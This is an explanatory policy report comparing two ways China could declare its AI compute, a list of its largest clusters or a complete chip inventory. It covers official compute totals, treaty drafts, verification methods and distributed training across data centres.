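# Declaring China's AI Compute: Largest Clusters or a Complete Inventory

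## Chinese AI compute and the idea of declaring it

AI compute is the processing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which are housed by the thousand in data centres. The Chinese government says that China has the world's second-largest stock of compute. An international agreement to limit or merely monitor AI training would probably begin with each government declaring the chips it has and the others checking that declaration.

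China could be asked to declare its AI compute in one of two ways. In a largest-cluster declaration, it would list only the installations big enough to train the most capable models, perhaps a few dozen sites. In a complete inventory, it would list every AI chip it holds or controls, with the location and holder of each, and keep the list up to date. That list would cover millions of chips. Neither kind of declaration appears to be required under any arrangement now in force between the United States and China, so any comparison of the two has to work from designs and from what outsiders know about Chinese chips.

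### Chips, clusters and a common unit

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C are examples. Chinese officials usually count accelerators as "cards", a term for the circuit board that carries the chip. A large model takes far more arithmetic than one accelerator can do in a reasonable time, so engineers wire many of them into a cluster, where the chips work on one job and constantly exchange intermediate results.

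Connecting the chips is a large part of the difficulty. Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026) described the Sugon 8000, a machine that can support more than 100,000 Chinese-made cards, and quoted an analyst who listed fast interconnects, storage, liquid cooling, job scheduling and long-term stability as the engineering problems at that scale. A hundred thousand accelerators in unconnected server rooms are therefore not a 100,000-card cluster. A machine that can support 100,000 cards may also not have them all installed, so a declaration would have to specify how many are. Whether distant data centres can count as one cluster is disputed.

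Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, or H100e. A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the peak for 8-bit numbers, following the research group Epoch AI. It puts China's stock of Ascend 910Cs at roughly 650,000 and converts them to 498,971 H100e, or about 0.77 H100e per chip. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would count as about 7,700 H100e. The 498,971 figure is only approximate, since the 650,000 is a rounded estimate.

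The H100e unit leaves out memory, networking and software, which sometimes matter more than what it includes. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The chip has little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it moves data in and out of memory quickly. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s in China and converts them to only 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. Yet it considers the H20 arguably *better* than the H100 for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The unit may instead overstate Huawei's chips, because outsiders do not know how much of the advertised peak performance they deliver in use. A declaration would do better to give the model and number of the chips and let readers do the conversion.

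### The official totals

China publishes a national total for AI compute, which it calls "intelligent computing power". The latest total is 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. One exaflops is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, or a thousand petaflops. Xie Cun, who heads the communications bureau of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced the figure on 20 October, as 周 and 赵 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

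Two older totals, 1,590 and 1,882 exaflops, also circulate, but they are counts from different dates. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate traces the 1,590 to a March 2026 speech on the website of the National Data Administration, the agency that coordinates data and computing policy. The agency's annual report, which it released in full on 8 June, gives the same total for the end of 2025, 1.59 million petaflops at FP16, according to 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at the industry ministry, gave the 1,882 figure on 21 April for the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the total for the end of June. The four totals make a plausible series, with growth of about 290, 300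 and then 410 exaflops a quarter. At the latest pace, a count three months old would miss nearly a sixth of the stock.

FP16 is a precision at which the chip stores each number in 16 bits. Most accelerators do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a total without a stated precision is uncertain by a factor of two. The end-of-2025 total is at FP16, as is the March 2026 total of 1.88 million petaflops reported by CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm. The June and September announcements gave no precision. FP16 is a reasonable guess for them because their totals fit smoothly into the series.

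Comparisons with scientific supercomputers are misleading for the same reason. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, compares the 1,882 exaflops with the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers on which China's fastest known machine reaches less than 0.1 exaflops. Most of the factor of 6,000 in the headline comes from differences in units and scope. As the story explains, the larger number counts simpler calculations in a format designed for AI. The Top500 also ranks only single machines whose owners choose to enter, and Chinese owners have stopped submitting their most advanced ones.

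What would 2,592 exaflops be in chips? An H100 peaks at about one petaflops at FP16, so the total corresponds to something like 2.6 million H100e. Treat that as an illustration. It assumes FP16, and it assumes that operators report the ordinary peak; chip makers also advertise a doubled peak for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, and if every operator used that one the answer would drop to 1.3 million. (ChinaTalk's independent estimate is 2.8 million, but that includes chips abroad which Chinese firms rent.)

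The government also counts large sites. In the same annual report, it counted 42 clusters of 10,000 cards or more at the end of 2025. It reported 52 at the end of September 2026, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Official statistics therefore already contain a crude version of each design, a count of large sites and a grand total, but neither is detailed enough to check. Fifty-two sites imply at least 520,000 chips, but the count treats a site with 10,000 cards the same as one with 100,000, and the published totals omit the owners, addresses and chip models that an inspector would need.

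### The national computing network

China is trying to run its scattered computing centres as something like a public utility. The National Data Administration leads much of this work, including "East Data, West Computing". This programme concentrates data centres in eight hub regions and sends computing work from the crowded east to the west. According to CGTN, the hubs held more than 80% of the country's intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026. The industry ministry runs a parallel effort to connect computing centres and let customers use them across regions. "The national computing network" is shorthand for these overlapping schemes, which no single operator runs.

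Capacity that joins the Administration's trial platform may only be monitored, which shows that it exists, or may also be available to schedule, which lets the platform place other people's jobs there. At the end of 2025 the platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops and had 96,000 available to schedule, according to 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The state could therefore see a little over half of China's AI compute through the platform and direct work to about 6% of it, based on the official total for that date. By the end of March 2026 the platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops out of 1.88 million, or 73%, according to CGTN. That share is comparable with the December one only if "connected" in CGTN's account means the same as "monitored" did in December.

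The share is much smaller on the industry ministry's side. UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reports that a national service platform for interconnected computing had pooled 362 exaflops by the end of September 2026, about 14% of the official total, and had issued 11.98 million "computing-power identifiers". It is unclear whether an identifier marks a chip, a server or a service for sale. The Sugon 8000 connects through a separate network, the National Supercomputing Internet, and its maker says universities, companies and individuals will be able to use it that way.

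This network would appeal to a treaty drafter because most of its capacity sits in eight known regions, a state platform already collects data on a good part of it, and some of the resources carry registration labels. The industry ministry also publishes a utilisation rate for computing facilities of all kinds (71.4% in Xinhua's July report), so it presumably has some way of learning how busy they are. In September 2026 the ministry announced integrated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

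A "nationwide" network may cover every province without including every chip. The network exists to match spare capacity with customers, so a company that keeps its own accelerators busy day and night, such as one training a frontier model, has little reason to offer them. Its data may therefore be least complete for the clusters that matter most to a largest-cluster declaration. Even a complete national platform would supply China's own data about itself, and a foreign verifier would still need an independent way to check that data.

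### Compute outside the network

Four kinds of compute can escape a declaration that China draws up from the network's records:

- Private compute is the accelerators that Chinese companies own and run for themselves without connecting them to a state platform.
- Smuggled compute is the chips that buyers bring into China in breach of American export controls, and that their holders have good reason not to register with anyone.
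- Overseas compute is the accelerators in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia, that Chinese companies own or rent and use from a distance.
- Military compute is the accelerators that the armed forces hold, or use through contractors, and that secrecy is likely to keep off any civilian register.

The kinds overlap, since a smuggled chip may well end up in a private cluster. The ministry's official total may also include some compute outside the network, such as a private data centre that no platform can schedule, but the published numbers are too coarse to tell.

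### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors judge a state's declaration on correctness and completeness, and both tests also apply to declarations of chips. Suppose a taxpayer accurately reports her salary and savings interest but leaves out the rent from a flat she lets. Her return is correct but incomplete. The tax office can check correctness by asking her employer and her bank, but to check completeness it has to search for unreported income without any leads from the return.

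Suppose China declared its 52 large sites. Inspectors could visit all of them, count the cards and might find no errors, but they would still not know whether there was a 53rd. To confirm that a largest-cluster declaration is complete, they would only need to rule out another large site. A complete inventory has to meet a much stricter standard, because a single undeclared server in a university basement would make it incomplete.

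### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, so far about incidents and safety. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the discussion.

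Xi's visit to Washington a few days later produced an agreement on both ideas. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November date in its own statement, summarised by ABC News in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

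The channel was not yet working by mid-November. VOA (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the next talks were planned to cover ways for the two countries to warn each other of safety problems, methods for testing advanced systems, and the management of misuse. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed public statements, which did not settle who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

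Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips over the objections of two Chinese ministries. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship, but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this. The Straits Times' *Trump,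 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip dispute went unresolved and that the presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

As far as the public record of the 2026 talks shows, neither government has proposed that either side declare its chips or clusters, whether in full or only above a certain size. Either government could have proposed this privately or in another forum.

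## What each standard would require China to declare

Neither government has proposed a text, so anyone comparing the two standards has to draft the clauses first. Some of that drafting has already been done. The US Commerce Department has worked out how American companies might report their largest clusters, and a group of researchers has written a full draft treaty that includes a chip register.

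### Declaring the largest clusters

Under the narrower standard, China would report every cluster whose accelerators have a combined peak speed above a set number of H100e. For each cluster, it would give the address, the model and number of chips, the network that connects them, the date of the count, and the controller (the company or state body that decides how to use the chips). It would also declare that no other cluster above the threshold exists on its territory or under its control.

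A drafter still has to choose the size and decide what makes a set of chips one cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, did both in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule for American companies. The text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, covers any set of machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link.

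Companies would report every quarter. They would also have to report clusters they plan to acquire within six months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The firm cites the government's assessment that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for clusters and very large training runs, so a list of only the largest clusters can be very short.

The threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but only about 50,500 at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is twice as fast. The clause does not specify a precision, so a site with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 77,000 H100e, would have to report under the 8-bit reading but not under the 16-bit one. A treaty would need to specify the precision along with the number.

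The network test also has a gap, because it is disputed whether a company could train one model on chips spread across ten cities without fast links between them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) avoid this question by defining a cluster by who controls the chips. They count chips as one large-scale cluster, wherever they are, if a single entity controls them and they have the combined power of thousands of high-end accelerators. They admit that this usage is unconventional, since it includes scattered chips that only run finished models.

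A control test would be hard to apply in China. At the end of 2025, the National Data Administration could schedule capacity equal to about 97,000 H100e, if the capacity figure is at FP16. It is unclear whether the agency therefore controls a cluster of that size, since the owners presumably still decide how most of those chips are used. The treaty would have to define how much power over a chip amounts to control. Otherwise, a large Chinese holder could divide its chips among subsidiaries and report nothing.

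Baker and colleagues set their scope at thousands of chips working for several months. They add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical, because frontier training was already approaching that scale in early 2025. They give two reasons for not going lower. A low threshold would reduce privacy by bringing inspectors into small clusters and eventually to consumer hardware. Inspectors also work from samples and approximate measurements, which makes a small violation hard to tell from noise.

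### Declaring every accelerator

A complete inventory would require China to report every accelerator on its territory or under its control, with the model, serial number, location and holder of each. China would also have to report every accelerator it adds, moves or retires, and state that the inventory is complete.

The first difficulty is defining "accelerator". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) borrows the criteria in US export controls, which cover chips based on their total performance, their performance for their size, or whether the maker markets them for data centres. The United States has already had to revise those criteria once, and China is unlikely to sign a treaty whose central definition the United States can rewrite. The definition also matters much more for a complete inventory than for a list of the largest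 clusters. For example, people own gaming cards in great numbers and can use them for AI. These cards would hardly affect a list of sites with 100,000 accelerators, but an inventory would have to include every one of them or leave a gap that someone might exploit.

Listing serial numbers is a burden, so a drafter might settle for batch counts, such as "12,000 Ascend 910Cs at this address". An inspector can check a batch count by walking the aisles, but she cannot tell whether she counted the same chips last week in another city. Serial numbers would let her detect this, and would also let her check a random sample instead of the whole hall. Scher and Thiergart propose this kind of sampling, along with a registry in which data-centre operators record the chips they own and where they are, and update the entry when a chip changes hands. China's "computing-power identifiers" might be a start,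 if they mark individual chips.

The inventory would also need to identify each chip's holder carefully, because a leasing firm may own a chip that a data-centre company operates and an AI developer rents. If the inventory named only the owner, it would be correct, but a verifier could not tell from it who trains which models.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The chip provisions follow from this severe limit.

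Under Article V, every set of chips above 16 H100e must be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they share a location, if the links between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. A building with three ordinary eight-chip servers would therefore have to be declared.

A set of chips can also cross the threshold on memory, at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In China, memory would often be the deciding test. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory but only 0.15 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so 14 H20s would exceed the memory limit, while more than a hundred would stay under the limit on speed.

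Each country would have 120 days to submit its register, listing the location, type and quantity of its chips, their interconnects, and serial numbers "where available". It would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves a chip, and monitoring of new chips from the factory onwards. Without these rules, the updates would be too slow for a stock growing as fast as China's. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Otherwise, a government could write off 5,000 chips as faulty and repair them somewhere else.

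This is almost a complete inventory, but sets of 16 H100e or fewer may stay off the register, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone combines small sets into a larger one. Scher and colleagues considered registering loose chips too, but decided against it because they expect few to remain once countries have listed all the clusters.

They chose a limit of 16 H100s mainly by working back from the training ban. Using 8-bit arithmetic and busy half the time, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Few hobbyists own that many, and smaller sets would be even harder to find. The authors call their numbers best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight.

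### One country, five declarations

An invented country has 1 million accelerators, each equal to one H100. Three large sites have 120,000 chips each. Twenty medium sites have 18,000 each, and another twenty have 4,000 each. There are also 2,000 small sites with 95 chips each, and 1,000 offices and laboratories with ten each. The table shows what the country would declare at different thresholds, counting each site as one cluster. The last two columns show how long a cluster exactly at the threshold would need for training runs of two sizes, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about precision and use.

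| Declare clusters above | Sites listed | Chips listed | Chips left out | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 | 360,000 | 640,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 23 | 720,000 | 280,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 43 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 16 H100e | 2,043 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 2 years | 200 years |
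| Every chip | 3,043 | 1,000,000 | 0 | n/a | n/a |

The right threshold depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids runs above 10^24 operations, a threshold of 10,000 chips is too high, because a site just below it could break the ban in little more than a day. If the limit is 10^26, the size at which the proposed American rule would start to require reports, a single site with fewer than roughly 1,000 chips would need years to exceed it, and a threshold of 16 looks lower than necessary. Pooling several unlisted sites would shorten all these times.

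Expanding the declaration from 23 sites to 43 adds only 80,000 chips. Expanding it from 43 to 2,043 adds 190,000 but requires declaring nearly fifty times as many sites. These figures are for an invented country, but the real pattern is probably similar. Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to data on AI supercomputers and concluded that a few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips. They therefore propose registering clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. They concede that this gives governments time to hide chips. In the invented country, for example, the owner of a 4,000-chip site would have ten days to empty it.

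A complete inventory also needs far more updating than the three-site list, which might not change at all in a quarter. If the invented country grew as fast as China did in the latest quarter, it would add about 186,000 chips in three months. That would mean some 2,000 new entries a day, plus updates for any chips that moved or broke.

The rule for what counts as one cluster matters most at the top of the table. If one company controls ten of the 18,000-chip sites and clusters are defined by address, each site is far below the 100,000-chip threshold. Under a control test like that of Baker and colleagues, the ten sites form one cluster of 180,000 chips, the largest in the country, and the declared total rises from 360,000 chips to 540,000. At a threshold of 16 chips, the company has to declare all ten sites under either rule.

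Any fixed threshold will soon be out of date. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third of the previous year's figure each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A threshold of 100,000 chips meant to catch a particular capability would therefore have to fall to about 11,000 after two years. But an agreement covering only the most advanced models of the day could let its threshold rise as developers build larger clusters. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

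### Vouching for the chips that are not on the list

When the invented country lists its three large sites, it also claims that its other 640,000 chips include no group of more than 100,000. Inspectors do not need the address of every chip, but they need some reason to believe that the chips are scattered, because 640,000 is enough for six hidden clusters above that size. With a complete inventory, the country instead claims that it has no chips beyond the 1,000,000 it lists.

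A verifier cannot necessarily identify clusters from an inventory. If it lists each chip's serial number and address but not its network or who controls it, then 120,000 chips in one building could be a single training cluster or could belong to thirty unrelated tenants.

Even a perfect list would be only part of verification. Baker and colleagues would have owners and users of large clusters declare what they have and how they use it. A verifier would then check that the declared work took place as described and followed the agreed rules. It would also check that no declared cluster was running large undeclared jobs, and that no large cluster was missing from the list, whether inside a known data centre or standing alone. Both standards concern ownership, so they help mainly with finding missing clusters. Ownership declarations are also easier to ask for, because they mostly reveal locations,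 whereas declarations of use reveal models and algorithms. The United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear bases were.

A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these checks was weakest, or cheat a little on several. It might run 60,000 undeclared chips in a secret site and divert another 60,000 in a declared one. Each amount is below a threshold of 100,000, but the total is above it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, for example setting the threshold for each check at half the amount the agreement is meant to detect.

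Researchers disagree about whether a verifier needs an inventory to check the short list. Baker and colleagues consider a chip registry helpful but not strictly necessary. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than data centres, because they expect a cheating government to spread its chips out. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Data centres are also a poor proxy for AI, because more than 80% of their electricity went to other work when Scher and Thiergart wrote. A rule requiring declaration of every site above 5 megawatts would therefore cover many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Chips, by contrast, come from a few factories.

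The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Scher and Thiergart want both kinds of monitoring and accept that searching for data centres may work if only sites above about 50,000 chips matter. Their case is strongest when the threshold is low or when scattered chips count as one cluster. It is mostly about how to check a declaration and leaves open how much China should have to declare.

An incomplete inventory can still prove that a list of the largest clusters is complete. Suppose inspectors know that the invented country has 1 million chips and have found 930,000 of them where the register places them. The 70,000 missing chips would make a claim of a complete inventory false, but on their own they are too few to form a hidden cluster of 100,000. If the threshold were 10,000, the missing chips could form six hidden clusters, and inspectors would have to find another 60,000 chips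 to rule out a hidden cluster. This method works only if inspectors know the total. China's official figure can be read as either 1.3 million or 2.6 million H100e, a difference large enough to hide a dozen clusters of 100,000.

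## How many chips frontier training needs, and whether they must be in one place

A list of China's largest clusters would cover frontier training only if that training needs a very large number of chips, all in one place. Frontier training still needs a very large number, although a developer can use far fewer by training for longer. The need to keep the chips together is much less clear, because engineers can now train one model across distant sites with a modest loss of efficiency.

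### From operations to chips

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Dividing that total by what one chip can do in the time available gives the number of chips:

chips = training operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^25 operations in that time needs about 3,200 H100s. The table applies the same assumptions to other runs. It counts each Ascend 910C as 0.77 H100e and also assumes 40% utilisation, which may be too high for that chip.

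| Training run | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Ascend 910Cs for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Illustration | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4,200 |
| Illustration | 10^26 | 32,000 | 42,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 161,000 | 209,000 |
| Grok 4 plus one year's growth | 2.5 × 10^27 | 804,000 | 1,040,000 |

The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes a run of 5 × 10^28 operations as 100 times larger than Grok 4, the largest run known at the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* still used Grok 4 as its example of a frontier model at the end of December 2025. Developers have presumably done larger runs since. The last row is a hypothetical run, extrapolated at fivefold growth a year. It would need more than the roughly 650,000 Ascend 910Cs that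 ChinaTalk thinks China has.

The best-documented Chinese run, DeepSeek's V3, was much smaller. It used about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre services firm Introl. A threshold of 10,000 H100e would have left that cluster off the list. But V3 is nearly two years old, and China's official compute total has more than doubled in the past year, so the newest Chinese runs are probably much larger.

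All these chip counts depend heavily on assumptions about arithmetic precision, utilisation and training time. For a run the size of Grok 4, a developer using 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation would need about 320,000 H100s to finish in 60 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation and 180 days, it would need about 32,000. None of these values is extreme: Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation in its own calculations, and the MIRI draft treaty assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50%. A threshold of 100,000 chips would therefore cover only the first of these runs, though both would produce much the same model.

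### Why the number keeps moving

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. It also estimated that the difficulty of moving data between chips would start to limit training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or a little over two years of growth at the recent pace.

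Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Scher and Thiergart, using a 2024 estimate, also put this improvement at about threefold a year, but estimates vary widely, and the differences compound. A model that takes 161,000 H100s to train today will take about 40,000 in two years if efficiency doubles each year, but only about 6,400 if it improves fivefold each year. Better algorithms come from ordinary research and engineering, so the pace could also rise if AI systems take over part of that work.

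At the threefold annual rate, a threshold of 100,000 H100e tied to a fixed capability would fall to about 11,000 in two years. If the threshold instead followed the largest training runs, it could rise fivefold a year and reach 2.5 million in the same period, more than 200 times the 11,000 figure.

Scher and Thiergart think watching the developers with the most compute may be enough if an agreement concerns only the most capable models at any given time. Those developers also benefit from better algorithms, so they tend to stay ahead. For China, however, a threshold that follows the global frontier could leave the list empty. A training run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days would need about 30% of the country's official compute total working on one job. The Sugon 8000, the largest Chinese machine described so far, supports somewhat more than 100,000 cards.

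Progress in algorithms also limits how long a developer can sensibly wait. If efficiency triples each year, there is no point in starting a run that will take two years. By waiting a year and then starting with better methods, the developer would finish after 20 months. More generally, delaying a run of T years by d years gives a total of d + T/3^d, and a short delay pays off whenever T is more than 1/ln 3, or about 11 months. (If efficiency only doubles each year, the limit is about 17 months.)

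The training time in the chip formula therefore has a rough upper limit. Over 11 months, a run the size of Grok 4 needs about 44,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, or 17,000 at 8-bit precision and 50%. A drafter who wants to catch such a run should start from 17,000 chips rather than 161,000.

Developers also spend a growing share of their compute after the initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more chip time than the adjustments. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect that involved more than 800 nodes, used four times as much compute to produce attempts as to update the model.

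Scattered chips can do this work well because they can produce attempts with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. The H20 also suits this work, but a site with 100,000 H20s counts as only about 15,000 H100e. A threshold set in H100e could therefore miss a site that does much of the work of training a frontier model.

Some risks do not depend on new training. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, monitoring may have to extend to the chips that run it. A cluster threshold does not help with this because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, small models run on a laptop.

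### What the chips send one another

The simplest way to share a training run between sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a copy of the model. At each step, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site works out how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) to do better on its share. The sites exchange these adjustments, called gradients, average them, and apply the same update to every copy before the next step. Chips within a site also exchange data in this way, as well as in others. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes them as updating each other several times a second.

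The volume of data is large because there is one gradient for every parameter. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 steps. Epoch AI calculates that at 60 megabits a second, a typical household upload speed, each exchange of gradients would take eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

A developer can deal with this by building much faster links or by exchanging data less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that less traffic will help both the largest cloud companies, which can train across their own distant data centres, and communities that pool their chips over the internet. The cloud companies matter more to a declaration because they already have enough chips for a frontier run.

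### Building faster links

Epoch AI estimated what a fully synchronised training run across 23 American data centres would require. The data centres, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre, would together draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's newer chips. They would complete a run of 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. Each step would take about five seconds of computing, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the data centres to exchange data.

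Data volume is a bigger problem than distance when training is split between sites, because a signal crosses the fibre in only 24 milliseconds. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run for a model with 72 trillion parameters, each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI still puts the cost of the network at about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

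This design exists only on paper, but companies have done smaller versions of it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-centre buildings near one another, and Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get the power. Extra links add points of failure, and every extra site needs its own permits and skilled workers.

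A single site can also provide enough compute for a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can do about 3 × 10^20 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, that comes to more than four times the total used to train Grok 4. A developer with a site like that has little reason to split a run across several sites, unless it wants an even larger run or a rule creates an incentive to split.

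In December 2025, China switched on the Future Network Test Facility, an optical network that links 40 cities across about 2,000 km. Chinese media reports, repeated by Introl, claim that data centres training together over this network reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl cites news articles for this figure and no technical report. It does not give the number of chips or the model used in the test, or explain what "efficiency" means.

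Liu Yunjie, who directs the project, said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes more than 500,000 steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on the new network. Without it, each step would take over 20 seconds longer, adding about 115 days in total. This compares the new network with a worse long-distance network, so it doesn't show how training across sites compares with training at a single site.

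The worse network may have been very slow. Liu's team also reported sending 72 terabytes of telescope data in under 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the regular internet. That is about 100 gigabits a second for the new network and less than 10 *megabits* a second for the regular internet, well below Epoch AI's figure for a household.

Even 100 gigabits a second is slow for this purpose. Sending one 16-bit number for each of 100 billion parameters would take 16 seconds, as long as Liu's entire step. To train a larger model at close to single-site speed, the data centres would have to use several such links, compress the data, or exchange it less often. All three are possible, and American researchers have published results that are nearly as good for small models. But the 98% figure has no primary source, so it should not count as evidence of what China can do.

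### Exchanging data less often

In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site works alone for a while. All M sites start from the same parameters θ and train their own copies for H steps, and site m ends up with parameters θ_m. The sites then average their changes,

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

and use Δ to update the shared θ, from which they all start again. If H is 100, the sites send a hundredth as much data. They can reduce it further by rounding each number to 4 bits or by sending only the largest changes.

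However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same number of operations. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small test with two machines. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 34.1 when the machines exchanged data at every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps and 36.4 every 512. Adding sites makes training less efficient still. Epoch AI reads earlier DiLoCo experiments as showing that going from one site to eight is like cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5.

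Newer results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one per step in the background, so the chips did not have to stop. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model and eight data centres, ordinary data parallelism needed links of 198 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second when it rounded the numbers it exchanged to 4 bits.

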